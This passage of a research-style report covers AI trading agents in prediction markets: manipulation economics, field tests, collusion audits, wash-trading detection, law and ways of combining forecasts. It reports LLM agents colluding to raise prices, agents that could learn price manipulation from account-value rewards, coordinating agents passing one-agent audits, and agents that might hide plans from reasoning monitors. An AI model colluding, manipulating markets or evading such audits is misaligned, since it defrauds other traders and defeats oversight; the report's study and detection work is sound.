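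The agents in Galanis's experiment held separate clues that together determined the answer, so they had some reason to delay sharing them. But they didn't plan around their own last turn, so their guarded messages are weak evidence of a bluffing strategy.

### When the information comes out anyway

The economist Michael Ostrovsky proved in 2012 that traders can't keep information out of the price forever by waiting or bluffing if the contract is what he calls separable. In his model, traders initially agree on how likely each situation is, and they keep getting chances to trade as the market's end approaches. In every equilibrium, the price then converges to the value that their pooled information implies, because if it stayed wrong, at least one trader could expect to profit by moving it.

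A contract is not separable if, for some starting beliefs, the traders would all agree on its value whatever each had learned, even though their pooled information would give a different value. Suppose a contract pays out if the US and EU regulators make the same decision. A trader who knows only the US decision still puts the chance at 50%, as does one who knows only the EU decision. The price stays at 50 cents because neither has a reason to move it, even though together they know the answer.

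The merger contract is separable because it pays out in only one of the four possible combinations of decisions. The US trader may wait or bluff, but Ostrovsky's theorem implies that the price will be right if trading continues for long enough. The price may still be wrong for someone who needs the forecast a month earlier. The theorem also assumes that traders draw every possible inference from the price, which Galanis's agents often failed to do.

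Chen and colleagues suggest paying less for later trades to encourage earlier trading. When traders have independent information and there is no fixed last round, they found no equilibrium in which traders reveal all their information within a finite number of trades. With the discount, the price approaches the right value at an exponential rate. But the discount may have to be steep. In the merger example, a US trader who knew of an approval would prefer honesty to waiting only if the second turn paid less than about 42% of the normal rate.

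### What a stake in the price is worth

A trader with an outside stake cares about the price as well as the outcome. In the earlier LMSR example, with b = 100, pushing the price from 50 to 65 cents had an expected cost of $4.72. Pushing it from 50 to 55 cents has an expected cost of about $0.50, so moving the price three times as far costs roughly nine times as much.

Suppose a side bet earns the agent 20 cents for every cent the price rises. Pushing the price up five cents earns $1 at an expected cost of 50 cents, while pushing it up 15 cents earns $3 at an expected cost of $4.72. A very small push costs almost nothing, so nearly any stake in the price makes some manipulation worthwhile. In a deeper market, the best push is smaller, but the incentive remains. With b = 100,000, the same agent's best push would be a thousandth of the size.

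A developer can accidentally give an agent an outside stake. Many trading programs are judged by the current value of their account, before the contracts settle. If an agent owns 200 Yes shares, pushing the price from 50 to 55 cents adds about $10 to the account on paper, at an expected cost of 50 cents. An agent that learned from its account value could learn to do this without being told to manipulate the price. Scoring agents only on settled contracts removes this incentive.

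### Can a manipulator make the price more accurate?

*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) argues that manipulation can make a forecast more accurate. The paper adds a manipulator with a target price to a version of the Kyle market, the standard model of informed trading. The other traders don't know the target but know its average, so they offset the average push and it has no effect on the price. For example, if everyone expects a campaign to push its candidate's price up by five cents, they sell enough to bring it back down by five cents.

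The unpredictable part of the push acts like noise trading, and informed traders make their money from noise traders. More noise makes information more valuable, so more people pay to acquire it.

The Kyle market used earlier shows how this could work. When n informed traders compete, each earns σ / ((n + 1)√n), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The price's average squared error is 1 / (n + 1). Suppose research costs each trader 0.19.

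| Noise (σ) | Informed traders who can cover the cost | Profit of each before the cost | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If a manipulator's unpredictable orders double the noise, two more traders find research worthwhile and the price becomes more accurate.

The argument applies to markets where people expect manipulation and have time to respond. In the blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson distinguishes this from the case where one manipulator trades and everyone else behaves as before, in which buying does push the price up. The benefit also depends on new traders having money and a way to learn the truth. If the new traders are copies of one language model with the same misreading, they bet more money on the same mistake.

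### What happened in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran the largest field test of manipulation. They used Manifold, a site where people traded with a play currency that they could turn into donations to charity. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. In the first group, they bought Yes shares until the price rose by five percentage points, and in the second, they bought No shares until it fell by five points. They left the third group alone.

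| Time since the trades | Gap between the Yes and No groups |
|---|---|
| At once | About 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Other traders reversed about a quarter of the effect in the first week but less than half of it in two months, even though bots looking for mispriced contracts made a large share of Manifold's trades.

Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders. After a week, they had reversed by 33% in markets with at least the median number of traders and by 17% in the rest. The reversal was 47% where the forecasting site Metaculus had the same question and 23% elsewhere, though that difference could be due to chance. An outside forecast would help because traders then have less need to treat the price as evidence. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, a price shock never faded when traders fully adopted the market price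 as their own belief.

These markets were very small, with 27 traders on average, and the researchers excluded any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move. At even odds, someone who knew the right price and undid a $2 push would expect to make only about ten cents. An AI agent would profit from correcting the error only if its research cost less than that.

The result is therefore weak evidence against Hanson and Oprea, whose argument depends on correcting the price being profitable enough to attract informed traders. It is stronger evidence against the common assumption that someone always corrects a manipulated price quickly.

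Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test in 110 markets that paid in a currency traders could exchange for dollars, moving prices by four points and spending an average of $15.72 per market. Prices again moved part of the way back over six days, but the sample was too small to show whether real money sped up the recovery. The researchers also raised two possibilities they didn't test. They suspect that a deliberate manipulator could do better than they did by trading repeatedly and varying the amounts. They also suggest that a price change of the same size might last longer in a very large market, because it would cost more to undo and other traders might think it reflected inside information.

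### A large trader among followers

Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated an election market with 100 well-informed traders and one very rich trader whose valuation was wrong and never changed. Their equations give a simple rule for the lasting error in the price:

price error = rich trader's share of the money × error in its valuation

A trader with 30% of the money who overvalues the contract by ten cents raises the price by three cents. In the simulations, the rich trader needed about 40% of the money to cause an error that the researchers considered meaningful. Well-informed traders made more money when the rich trader was present. This supports the first half of Hanson and Oprea's argument, but the number of informed traders was fixed, so the extra profit couldn't attract more of them.

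The researchers then had the other traders update their beliefs by giving a herding weight of h to the market price and a weight of 1 − h to their own estimates. Low and moderate herding weights made little difference to how quickly the market recovered after the rich trader pushed the price. When traders relied completely on the market price, recovery was slower and the price oscillated.

The researchers' formula for the lasting error leaves out herding, but their equations suggest that even moderate herding can matter. If the other traders' own estimates are exactly right, and they give equal weight to those estimates and the price, the three-cent error grows to about 4.6 cents, because they absorb part of the rich trader's mistake from the price and trade on it. If they rely entirely on the price, nothing pulls it back towards the truth and it drifts the full ten cents. The simulations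 may show less of this because they ran for only 100 periods and traders' wealth and holdings kept changing.

The traders in this model follow fixed rules and receive fresh information about the true value in every period, which makes the market easier to correct than most real ones. The rich trader isn't strictly a manipulator, because it believes the wrong number and has no outside stake. In real markets, a large bet alone isn't enough to tell whether a trader was trying to move the price or expected to win. Smart and colleagues cite, for example, a French trader who bet $45 million on Donald Trump in 2024 and temporarily raised Trump's odds on Polymarket.

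If most of the money belonged to agents that copy the displayed price, as GPT-4.5 nearly did on ForecastBench, the market would resemble the simulation with full herding. A manipulator would then need much less than 40% of the money, because few other traders would trade against the manipulator.

### Have AI agents manipulated a market?

None of the experiments discussed so far found an AI agent that chose on its own to manipulate a live prediction market. The models in Prediction Arena took positions too small to move prices, so that experiment could not have revealed much manipulation. The malicious agents in the LMSR markets of Begin and colleagues bet against the right answer because the researchers told them to. Traders on Polymarket appear to have manipulated the cryptocurrency prices that settle short-lived contracts, but the evidence doesn't show whether an AI made the decision.

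## How can collusion, herding and manipulation be told apart in a live market?

Public trading records can reveal an unusual pattern, but they rarely reveal its cause. Suppose ten accounts buy Yes within a minute and push a contract from 40 cents to 55. Several causes could produce these same trades. The agents trading for the accounts may all have interpreted the same court filing correctly. They may have copied the first buyer, or run on one model and shared its error about the filing. Or one owner with a side bet on the price may control all ten accounts.

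An investigator can't answer the question from a contract's settlement either, because a contract worth 40 cents still pays out 40% of the time. The investigator would need about 85 contracts with unrelated outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting that contracts priced at 55 cents were really worth 40.

The best evidence comes from changing one thing, such as the price an agent sees or the model it runs on, and checking whether its trades change. Outsiders can rarely do this, but they can look for signs that fit one cause better than another and try to rule out innocent explanations.

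| Behaviour | Trace in prices | Trace in trades | Response to a change | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit collusion | Spreads stay wide, or prices absorb news slowly | Agents trade less than their information justifies, at a high profit | If one agent competes harder, rivals retaliate and later relent | Few traders, high risk, or one trader buying gradually |
| Herding | A move continues without fresh news | Forecasts stay close to the displayed price | Hiding the price changes the forecast | The price contains news the agent lacks |
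| Shared errors | Prices miss in the same direction on similar questions | Accounts take the same side and lose money together | Changing the model changes the forecast, but hiding the price does not | Bad luck on a sound forecast |
| Manipulation | The price jumps without news, then partly recovers | An account buys at prices where it expects to lose | The buying stops when the outside stake ends | A confident trader, inside information, or a hedge |

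A hedge is a bet that offsets a loss elsewhere. An exporter might knowingly overpay for a contract that pays out if new tariffs are introduced, because those tariffs would hurt its business.

### Slow prices and unusual profits

A screen for slow reaction measures how much of each price move after news came late. It needs a list of news items, their exact times and the prices around them. If a contract rises from 40 to 70 cents in the hour after a ruling, but only reaches 50 in the first five minutes, two thirds of the move came late. The investigator has to choose the news items without looking at where prices ended up, since picking only the big moves would make almost any market look slow.

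Prices that adjust slowly are weak evidence of collusion, because a single trader who buys gradually to avoid moving the price produces the same pattern as two who hold back together. Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, found that at prices between 20 and 80 cents, purchases on Polymarket tend to follow purchases and sales tend to follow sales. They attribute this partly to a small group of market makers who adjust their quotes slowly. The top 1% of the wallets that post offers account for 84% of the volume on that side of the trade.

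A screen also needs data on which side started each trade. The blockchain records this, but researchers without such a record usually infer it from whether the price has just risen or fallen. Qin and Yang checked that rule against the blockchain and found it was right 49.8% of the time, no better than chance.

Profit screens look for accounts that win more than chance would explain, but luck alone produces many candidates. Among 1,000 wallets that each bet at random on 20 even-odds events, about 130 will win at least 13 times. The problem gets worse when events are linked. Someone who bets on one party in 20 close races may in effect be making a single bet on the national mood, so half of such bettors could appear highly skilled through luck.

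*Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2027) measured this problem in simulations of wallets with and without real skill. When a test treated linked events as independent, 12.5% to 39.4% of the wallets it identified as skilled were merely lucky. A test that accounted for the links reduced this to between 0.4% and 0.6%. That result assumes the investigator knows which events are linked, which is harder to judge in a real market.

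Even a real advantage may not come from collusion. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* reports that 52% of long-shot bets on military and defence events succeeded, compared with 25% for political markets in general. Inside information is a more plausible explanation for such a record than rivals holding back from competing with each other.

Profit is more useful for separating shared errors from shared knowledge. Accounts that repeatedly buy together are probably making the same mistake if they lose money, and probably have the same good information if they make money. Telling the two apart still takes many settled contracts, and an account's profits on one exchange may leave out a hedge or side bet elsewhere.

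### Regret audits

A regret audit measures how much more a seller could have earned by charging other prices if its rivals had behaved the same way. In the two-firm pricing game, when both firms charge the monopoly price, each has a regret of $73 per period, the extra profit it could have made by undercutting the other. When both charge the competitive price, regret is zero. A firm that keeps passing up such gains is not competing, even if no one can find evidence of an agreement.

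*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) introduced the audit, and Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, extended it to sellers that never use some prices. The auditor needs one seller's prices, its sales at those prices, and the probability with which its algorithm chose each price. The audit then has four steps:

1. Estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices. For prices it sometimes charges, its own random choices provide the data. For a price it never charges, assume that it would have sold as much as at the next lower price it does use. This is the most that could be true if sales fall as prices rise.
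2. For each price the seller charged, find the replacement that would have added the most profit, and sum the gains.
3. Repeat the calculation for every production cost the seller might plausibly have, and keep the lowest regret.
4. Add a margin for statistical error and compare the result with a threshold.

Step 2 measures swap regret, as Hartline (2026) calls it in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. A weaker measure compares the seller's total profit only with what the best single price would have earned. Two sellers can both do well on the weaker measure while charging more than the competitive price, as Hartline, Wang and Zhang proved, but they cannot both do well on swap regret while charging that much.

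Step 3 creates a loophole. In a simulation, two Q-learners with costs of 10 and 20 cents settled on prices of 60 and 65 cents, about 10 cents above the competitive level. The first seller's estimated regret was about 1.2 cents at its true cost of 10 cents, but the estimate fell to about 0.3 cents if the auditor allowed for a cost of 30 cents. With a threshold of 0.6 cents, the auditor would catch the seller using the true cost but clear it using the higher one.

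The audit also needs a lot of data. Suppose a seller uses ten prices of up to $1 and charges each at least 5% of the time. With a threshold of one cent and a 5% error rate, the formula requires about 7.3 billion rounds to guarantee a reliable verdict. This is a worst-case figure, and the simulation used only a million rounds. Qin and Yang's archive of 41 months of trading on Polymarket contains 1.2 billion trade records for all accounts combined.

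In a prediction market, the auditor doesn't know the trader's belief, rather than its cost. A trader who believes an event is 80% likely but stops buying at 60 cents looks the same as one who believes it is 60% likely. To calculate the trader's regret, the auditor needs a record of what the trader believed before trading.

Even with that record, regret shows only that an agent passed up profit, not why. In the Kyle market, a trader who holds back has the same regret whether it does so to avoid punishment or because it stopped placing large orders after bad luck. A manipulator would also show regret if the auditor knew its belief but not its side bet. A low regret score does not rule out collusion. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that coordinating agents can sometimes pass audits that examine one agent at a time.

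### Combining several tests

Electricity market researchers have tried to distinguish collusion from ordinary market power, which a firm has when customers have few alternatives. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* began with 18 versions of a simulated market with four power generators and chose the three most suspicious for closer study.

The researchers ran three tests. In a forced-deviation test, they made one agent depart from its usual strategy to see how its rivals responded. They also retrained the agents with very little memory and almost no concern for future profits, which should remove any threat of punishment. Finally, they let the agents take turns switching to whatever bid was most profitable at that moment. If the agents had been colluding, the first to switch should gain initially but end up worse off once the others followed.

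Two of the three cases were consistent with collusion on all three tests, and the third was consistent with it on none. The researchers attribute the high prices in the third case to transmission limits that shielded some generators from competition.

Even in the two positive cases, retraining removed the punishment but did not consistently lower the bids, so the agents could probably have kept prices high without any threat. An investigator who ran only the forced-deviation test would have found real punishment and overestimated how much it contributed to the high prices.

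A lone market maker in an obscure contract has the same kind of power, since it can keep a ten-cent spread without anyone's cooperation. An outsider cannot retrain its software, but can compare spreads in similar contracts with one, two and five market makers. If spreads are wide only where one firm quotes, market power is the simpler explanation. If they stay wide with five, collusion becomes more plausible, though all five may just face the same risk of trading against insiders.

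### An agent's reasoning as evidence

LLM agents often write out their reasoning before they act, so an investigator could read it. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested how well this works with nine models in the pricing game. All nine were tested in markets with two sellers, and eight were also tested in markets with three. Lee and Park checked in two ways whether each agent's reasoning matched its behaviour.

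One check compared the influences the agent described with the price history. If the agent wrote that its rival's price affected its own, the history should show that link. The other check compared the agent's stated attitude with its prices. An agent that said it wanted to cooperate should price above its rival's last price, and one that said it wanted to compete should price below it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most collusive model. With two sellers, it raised profits 98% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Its stated intent was openly cooperative and its prices matched, but it scored only 0.68 out of 1 for describing the influences on its prices. GPT-5 scored highest on that measure, at 0.94, and still raised profits 56% of the way to the monopoly level. With three sellers, the profit gains fell to 36% for Claude and 27% for GPT-5.

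An agent's accurate account of its behaviour is therefore not evidence that it is competing. Lee and Park's title makes the stronger claim that monitoring an agent's reasoning "cannot detect collusion", which their results do not support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explicitly stated its cooperation. None of the six open models used cooperative language, and five of them earned less than the competitive profit when there were two sellers. Checking the agents' reasoning for stated intent to cooperate would have worked fairly well here, although it might fail with an agent that had learned to conceal its plans.

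Claude's low score may also be weak evidence of its honesty. The statistical tests measure whether changes in one variable predict later changes in another, so they can detect little when an agent holds its price steady. Lee and Park measured collusion by profits alone, so their results do not show which agents would have punished a rival.

A line in an agent's reasoning such as "the market probably knows something I don't" would suggest herding. The investigator could rerun the agent with the price hidden. If its forecast moves from 40% to 70%, it was following the price. If the forecast stays at a mistaken 20%, the error came from somewhere else. Models do not always give the same answer twice, so the agent needs several runs with the price and several without it.

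In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rank the evidence about trading agents. They place an agent's own explanation lowest, below records from exchanges, brokers and blockchains that the agent cannot alter.

### Wallets that trade with each other

Wash trading does not necessarily move the price, but the fake volume can mislead people into thinking that many traders support a forecast. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind the Columbia estimate of 25% for Polymarket.

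The method starts by scoring each wallet on how regularly it closes its positions before settlement. A high score proves little, because honest market makers also buy and sell constantly. The method therefore repeatedly adjusts each wallet's score towards the scores of the wallets it trades with.

For example, suppose a wallet's own habits and its partners' scores count equally toward its final score. Two wash traders who start at 0.95 and trade only with each other stay at 0.95. A market maker who starts at 0.95 but serves customers who start at 0.10 ends at about 0.67. The method counts a trade as a likely wash trade only if both wallets have high final scores.

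It flagged 14% of 1.26 million wallets. The share of weekly volume it flagged peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and returned to about 20% in early October. Over the whole period, it flagged 45% of volume in sports markets, 17% in election markets, 12% in politics markets and 3% in cryptocurrency markets.

Nobody knows the true figures, so the researchers looked for independent signs of common ownership, such as direct transfers between wallets and shared display names. These signs pointed to some clusters of tens of thousands of wallets that traded almost entirely among themselves. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers did not suggest that Polymarket itself was responsible. They cite the lack of identity checks and trading fees, and traders' hopes that Polymarket would reward heavy users with free crypto tokens.

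A narrower method gives a much lower number. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) counts only trades in which a wallet deals with itself or immediately reverses a trade, and finds a median of 0.97% across 600 markets, which it presents as a lower bound. Polymarket has blocked wallets from trading with themselves since April 2023, so anyone who wants to fake volume has to use several wallets, and a narrow rule will often miss those trades.

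Both estimates may be inaccurate for Polymarket today. The exchange introduced trading fees in stages between January and March 2026, which makes wash trading more expensive. Growth in automated trading could also cause more false alarms, since two legitimate market-making bots that trade mostly with each other would look much like wash traders.

Wallets can have a common owner without trading with each other. Xu and colleagues looked for such wallets in auctions where specialist firms bid to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions. They removed the part of each bid that public information could explain and measured how strongly the remainders were correlated. Flagging pairs with a correlation above 0.80 caught 96% of the known same-owner pairs and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others.

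A 5% error rate is high when common ownership is rare. If 20 out of 1,000 pairs share an owner, the method will find about 19 of them and wrongly flag about 53 others. More data did not solve the problem. Even after Xu and colleagues removed pairs with known or suspected links, 5% of the remaining pairs had correlations above a level somewhere between 0.50 and 0.81.

Xu and colleagues therefore recommend counting independent decision-makers instead of trying to prove a conspiracy. On one day, 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 known or apparent operators. Judged by how often each identity led the bidding, the market was as concentrated as one with about 15 equal competitors. Grouping the identities by operator reduced that number to about four. The same calculation for a prediction market would show how many separate owners were behind a price, though two owners could still rely on the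 same model.

### What different records would add

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket's blockchain | Both wallets, the price, the size, who started the trade, and transfers between wallets | Unfilled orders, owners' names and models |
| An exchange's account data | Verified owners and every order, including cancelled ones | The model behind an order and its reasons |
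| An agent's own logs | Model version, prompt, evidence, forecast before trading, and human approvals | What other accounts did |

Polymarket matches orders away from the blockchain, so the blockchain record omits quotes that nobody accepted. Those quotes are the most important evidence about market makers, because a market maker could punish a rival by narrowing its own spread without any trade taking place. Researchers can record the order book as it changes, but they can't recover it from the blockchain later.

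Kalshi can see which customer placed each order, but it can't rule out coordination from verified names alone, because two customers can make a private arrangement off the exchange. It also can't tell from names whether a thousand unrelated customers are using the same model.

Disclosing the model behind each account would help most with shared errors. Investigators could compare accounts that use the same model with accounts that don't, and estimate the effective number of forecasters behind a price. Trading data alone might never reveal that two accounts share a model. In a bidding experiment with 20 language models, Xu and colleagues accounted for the information both agents in a pair could see, and found a correlation of only 0.05 between agents on the same model and almost exactly zero between agents on different models. The shared model had a real effect, but it was far too small to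 notice among correlations of 0.50 or more between apparently unrelated bidders.

A reviewer would need to know more than the name of the model behind each account. Companies update the models they host, so two accounts with the same label may run different versions. Their sources may also differ, and accounts running different models may have read the same misleading article. Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of record that a reviewer would need, including the model version, the time each input arrived, the agent's memory and any human intervention. They found no study of trading agents that kept all ten.

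The most valuable data to record from a forecasting agent would be its probability estimates before and after it sees the market price. A gap between the two would show how far the agent deferred to the market. A gap between the second estimate and the agent's trades would show that it was holding back or was willing to trade at a loss. The exchange would have to store each estimate as it was made, so that nobody could rewrite it later.

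Exchanges could collect these records confidentially and publish only aggregate figures, such as each model family's share of trading volume. Publishing the model behind each account would let manipulators work out whose mistakes to exploit.

### What the law covers

US antitrust law generally requires proof of an agreement. Hartline, Wang and Zhang note that collusion without communication is not illegal under current legal theory. The US Justice Department's 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, which sells software for setting apartment rents, therefore alleged that landlords used the software to share confidential information. San Francisco avoided the question of agreement by banning the use of algorithms to set rents.

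Market-making agents that learned separately to keep spreads wide would probably fall outside antitrust law, even if a forced-deviation test showed that they punished each other for deviating. A supplier that passed one customer's private orders to another's agent would be much closer to the RealPage case. A company that coordinates its own agents raises a different problem, because it cannot form an illegal agreement with itself.

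Proving intent is another obstacle. Ghaemi points out in *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* that coordination between LLM agents can come from training and repeated interaction, without any person having decided to collude. An agent's written plan to keep prices high could help show what the software did, but not that its owner wanted this or knew about it.

A trader can break commodities law without an agreement with competitors. The Commodity Exchange Act, which covers event contracts on US exchanges, bans wash trading, price manipulation and fraud. To prove price manipulation, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) generally has to show that a trader was able to influence the price, meant to make it artificial and succeeded. The CFTC's anti-fraud rule also covers reckless deception and trading on information obtained through fraud or a breach of duty.

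These rules fit a person who tells an agent to push up a price, but they fit less well when a developer rewards an agent for the current value of its account and the agent learns to push prices by itself. The CFTC would struggle to prove that the developer intended this. A developer who noticed the behaviour in the agent's logs and left the agent running would have a weaker defence.

Herding and shared errors are legal under both bodies of law, since customers may copy a price or rely on the same faulty model. Rules on how firms manage their models could reduce the harm, but they do not yet fully cover AI agents. Ren and colleagues report that US banking regulators replaced their guidance on model risk in April 2026 and left AI agents out of the new version. The European Union's markets regulator, by contrast, holds investment firms fully responsible for trading algorithms they obtain from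 others.

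## What happens to combined AI forecasts, and which designs keep them accurate?

A combined forecast is more accurate than the individual forecasts when their errors cancel out and they draw on different evidence. Collusion, herding, shared errors and manipulation each interfere with this, but they distort the combined forecast in different ways, so no single correction works for all four.

When informed traders hold back together, the price stops too close to where it started. In the earlier Kyle example, it rose from 50 cents to about 65 instead of 70. Anyone who knew this could correct the forecast by increasing the price movement by a third. Herding calls for the opposite correction. If one agent finds evidence for 70% and two others copy its forecast, a reader who treats the three forecasts as independent counts the same evidence three times and becomes overconfident. Agents that share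 an error also agree with each other, but averaging their forecasts can't remove the error.

How much manipulation biases a combined forecast depends on how the forecasts are pooled. If five agents forecast 50% and one of them raises its forecast to 99%, the average rises to about 60%, while the median stays at 50%.

### Pushing a forecast away from 50%

Forecasters often combine probabilities as log odds. The log odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%. They are useful because separate pieces of evidence can be added together.

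If three agents put the chance of a merger at 60%, 70% and 80%, their log odds are 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39. The average is 0.88, which converts back to a probability of 70.7%. Many forecasters then extremize the result, which means multiplying the average log odds by a number above 1 to push the forecast away from 50%.

The right multiplier depends on where the forecasts came from. If all three agents started at 50% and each found separate evidence, their log odds should be added, which is the same as multiplying the average by 3 and gives a forecast of 93.3%. If they all read the same article but judged it differently, the evidence should count only once, and the unmultiplied average of 70.7% is reasonable. The table shows the expected Brier score, where lower is better.

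| Agents' evidence | Right probability | Score without the push (70.7%) | Score with the push (93.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 93.3% | 0.114 | 0.062 |
| The same article | 70.7% | 0.207 | 0.259 |

With repeated evidence, the push makes the forecast worse than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25.

Most groups fall between these extremes. If the agents' signals are equally reliable, have normally distributed noise, and have the same correlation between every pair, the right multiplier is the effective number of forecasters. For three agents with a correlation of 0.4, that number is about 1.7, and the forecast becomes 81%. Peng and colleagues cite work by Satopää and others that also ties the right amount of extremizing to how much forecasters' information overlaps.

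The combined forecast also has to be pushed away from the base rate, the share of similar events that happen, rather than from 50%. Suppose only 10% of similar mergers succeed, and three agents with separate favourable evidence each say 30%. Pushing away from 50% lowers the forecast to 7%. Pushing away from 10% raises it to 86%, because each agent's evidence alone was enough to raise the probability from 10% to 30%.

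LLM forecasts sometimes need the opposite treatment. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, found that their agents were too confident that unlikely events would happen. They therefore averaged the agents' forecasts and, if the average was above 30%, halved its distance from 30%, so an average of 70% became 50%.

### A crowd of fifteen models

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models for probabilities on 254 Yes/No questions from the play-money site Manifold. The models ranged from Mistral 7B to Claude Opus 4.6, and none could search the web. Some models' training data probably included the answers to older questions, so Douven compared pooling methods on the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended.

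| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Median of the models | 0.343 |
| Plain average | 0.313 |
| Small neural network | 0.264 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |

The average in log odds did even worse than the median. It gives extreme forecasts more influence, which reduces accuracy when models are confident but wrong. The neural network and the logistic regression learned from earlier questions how much weight to give each model, but only the regression beat a constant forecast of 50%, and not by much.

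Douven argues that the learned weights exploit differences between the models' errors. Models with more independent errors did tend to receive larger weights, while accuracy had almost no effect. But some of the improvement may come from making more cautious forecasts. A simple formula that used only the difference between Gemini Pro's and Claude Haiku's forecasts scored 0.243. The formula can only produce forecasts between 27% and 73%, so it avoids the large penalties for confident mistakes.

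On the main set of 208 questions, the models' average scored 0.266. Manifold's price in August 2025, when the most recent training data ended, scored 0.132, so the AI crowd's error was about twice the market's. The gap doesn't show how much damage correlated errors did, because the models and the traders also had different information. For 13 of the 15 models, training data ended before August 2025, in one case more than two years before. The traders could also follow the news and respond to each other.

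The models were also inaccurate individually, scoring about 0.34, and averaging lowered that by about 0.08. Even when Douven compared each model with the market price from the month the model's training data ended, the model's error was 1.6 to 2.6 times the market's. Spiro found a similar gap on Metaculus without combining any models, with the human community scoring 0.084 and the best model 0.161.

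A test of correlation would need two crowds with equally accurate and equally informed members, one with more correlated errors than the other.

### Do AI forecasts improve on the market price?

An AI forecast that is less accurate than the market price can still improve accuracy when the two are combined, if it contains information the price doesn't reflect. The newest test, *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026), found no such benefit. In September 2026, Tao, Li and Fan selected 150 open questions from Kalshi and Polymarket, and every two days they saved the results that four search services returned for them. They later removed any results that showed the market price and gave the rest of one service's results to GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The table covers the last forecast on each of the 144 questions that had settled.

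| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.217 |
| Average of the four models | 0.219 |
| Half models, half market price | 0.189 |
| One fifth models, four fifths market price | 0.179 |
| Market price alone | 0.176 |

A blend's Brier score is a quadratic function of the weight given to the models, and these figures imply that even a tiny weight would have made the last forecasts slightly worse. Across all collection dates, the blend that gave the models one fifth of the weight scored 0.200, practically tied with the market's 0.199.

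The earlier *AIA Forecaster* study found that a blend with about one third AI beat the price in heavily traded markets. The difference may be because its system ran its own searches, while the ForecastGym models could read only results that another model had requested. When Tao and colleagues examined the forecasts that trailed the market most, Gemini attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading. Gemini knew the outcomes, so its judgments are only a rough guide.

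Blending also helped in *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), which studied markets on whether executives would use particular words on earnings calls. There, relevant text made the models' own forecasts much better.

Adding more models to a combined forecast doesn't reliably make it more accurate. Peng and colleagues tested pairs of weaker models against the strongest model in their group. With learned weights, 28% of pairs matched or beat it, compared with 6% with equal weights. Groups of four or five models did so no more often than pairs. These results may overstate the benefit of learned weights, because related questions could appear in both the data used to fit the weights and the data used to test them.

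*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament on predicting the success of new ventures, in which combining forecasters rarely improved on the best one. Combining the top three models, or all 20, gave worse results than the best model alone. The best model is a demanding standard for a combined forecast, because a buyer doesn't know in advance which model that will be.

### Designs and what they cost

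| Design | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record a forecast before showing the price | Herding | A second forecast for every question |
| Use different models and sources | Shared errors | Some models are weaker, or each agent sees less evidence |
| Give correlated forecasters less weight | Repeated evidence | Many settled questions, and new estimates when models change |
| Limit each owner's total position | Manipulation by one rich owner | Identity checks, and less money from informed traders |
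| Subsidise traders who correct prices | Slow correction and joint restraint | The operator's money |
| Use payments that resist coalitions | Forecasters who misreport together | Higher payments, with some incentives to lie remaining |

Researchers have tested the designs near the top of this table much more directly than those near the bottom.

When Tao and colleagues showed Gemini the market price, its forecasts moved about halfway to it. Gemini's Brier score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the price's. Seeing the price helps someone who relies on Gemini alone, but not someone who plans to blend its forecast with the price, because the blend then counts the price twice. Suppose the price is 40%, and Gemini's forecast would be 70% without seeing it and 55% after seeing it. A blend that gives Gemini one third of the weight comes to 50% with the first forecast and 45% with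 the second. Recording Gemini's forecast before showing it the price avoids this double counting.

An agent asked for its forecast first can still find the price online, so its forecast may not be independent. Tao and colleagues had to remove 6.5% of all search results for this reason.

An exchange could also collect sealed orders and execute them together at one price. Agents then couldn't copy others' orders within the same batch, but prices would take longer to reflect news. According to Aldridge, Taiwan's stock exchange replaced such auctions with continuous trading in 2020, and prices became more efficient mainly for small and medium-sized companies. Batching would therefore probably harm prices most in thinly traded contracts. It also does little to keep agents' forecasts independent if they can see the price on another exchange.

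Li and colleagues built a panel of agents that all used the same model but saw partly different evidence. Every agent saw the half of the documents most relevant to the question, and the researchers divided the rest among the agents. The agents then exchanged arguments and the documents supporting them, but not their probabilities.

The panel's Brier score was 13% better than the best competing method on 250 Polymarket questions, and 18% better on 231 questions from another benchmark. The second result is the more reliable test because the researchers had tuned their final correction on the Polymarket questions. Most of the benefit of discussion disappeared when all agents saw the same documents. Giving the agents 30%, 50% or 70% of the documents in common made no detectable difference, probably because they passed the important ones to each other anyway.

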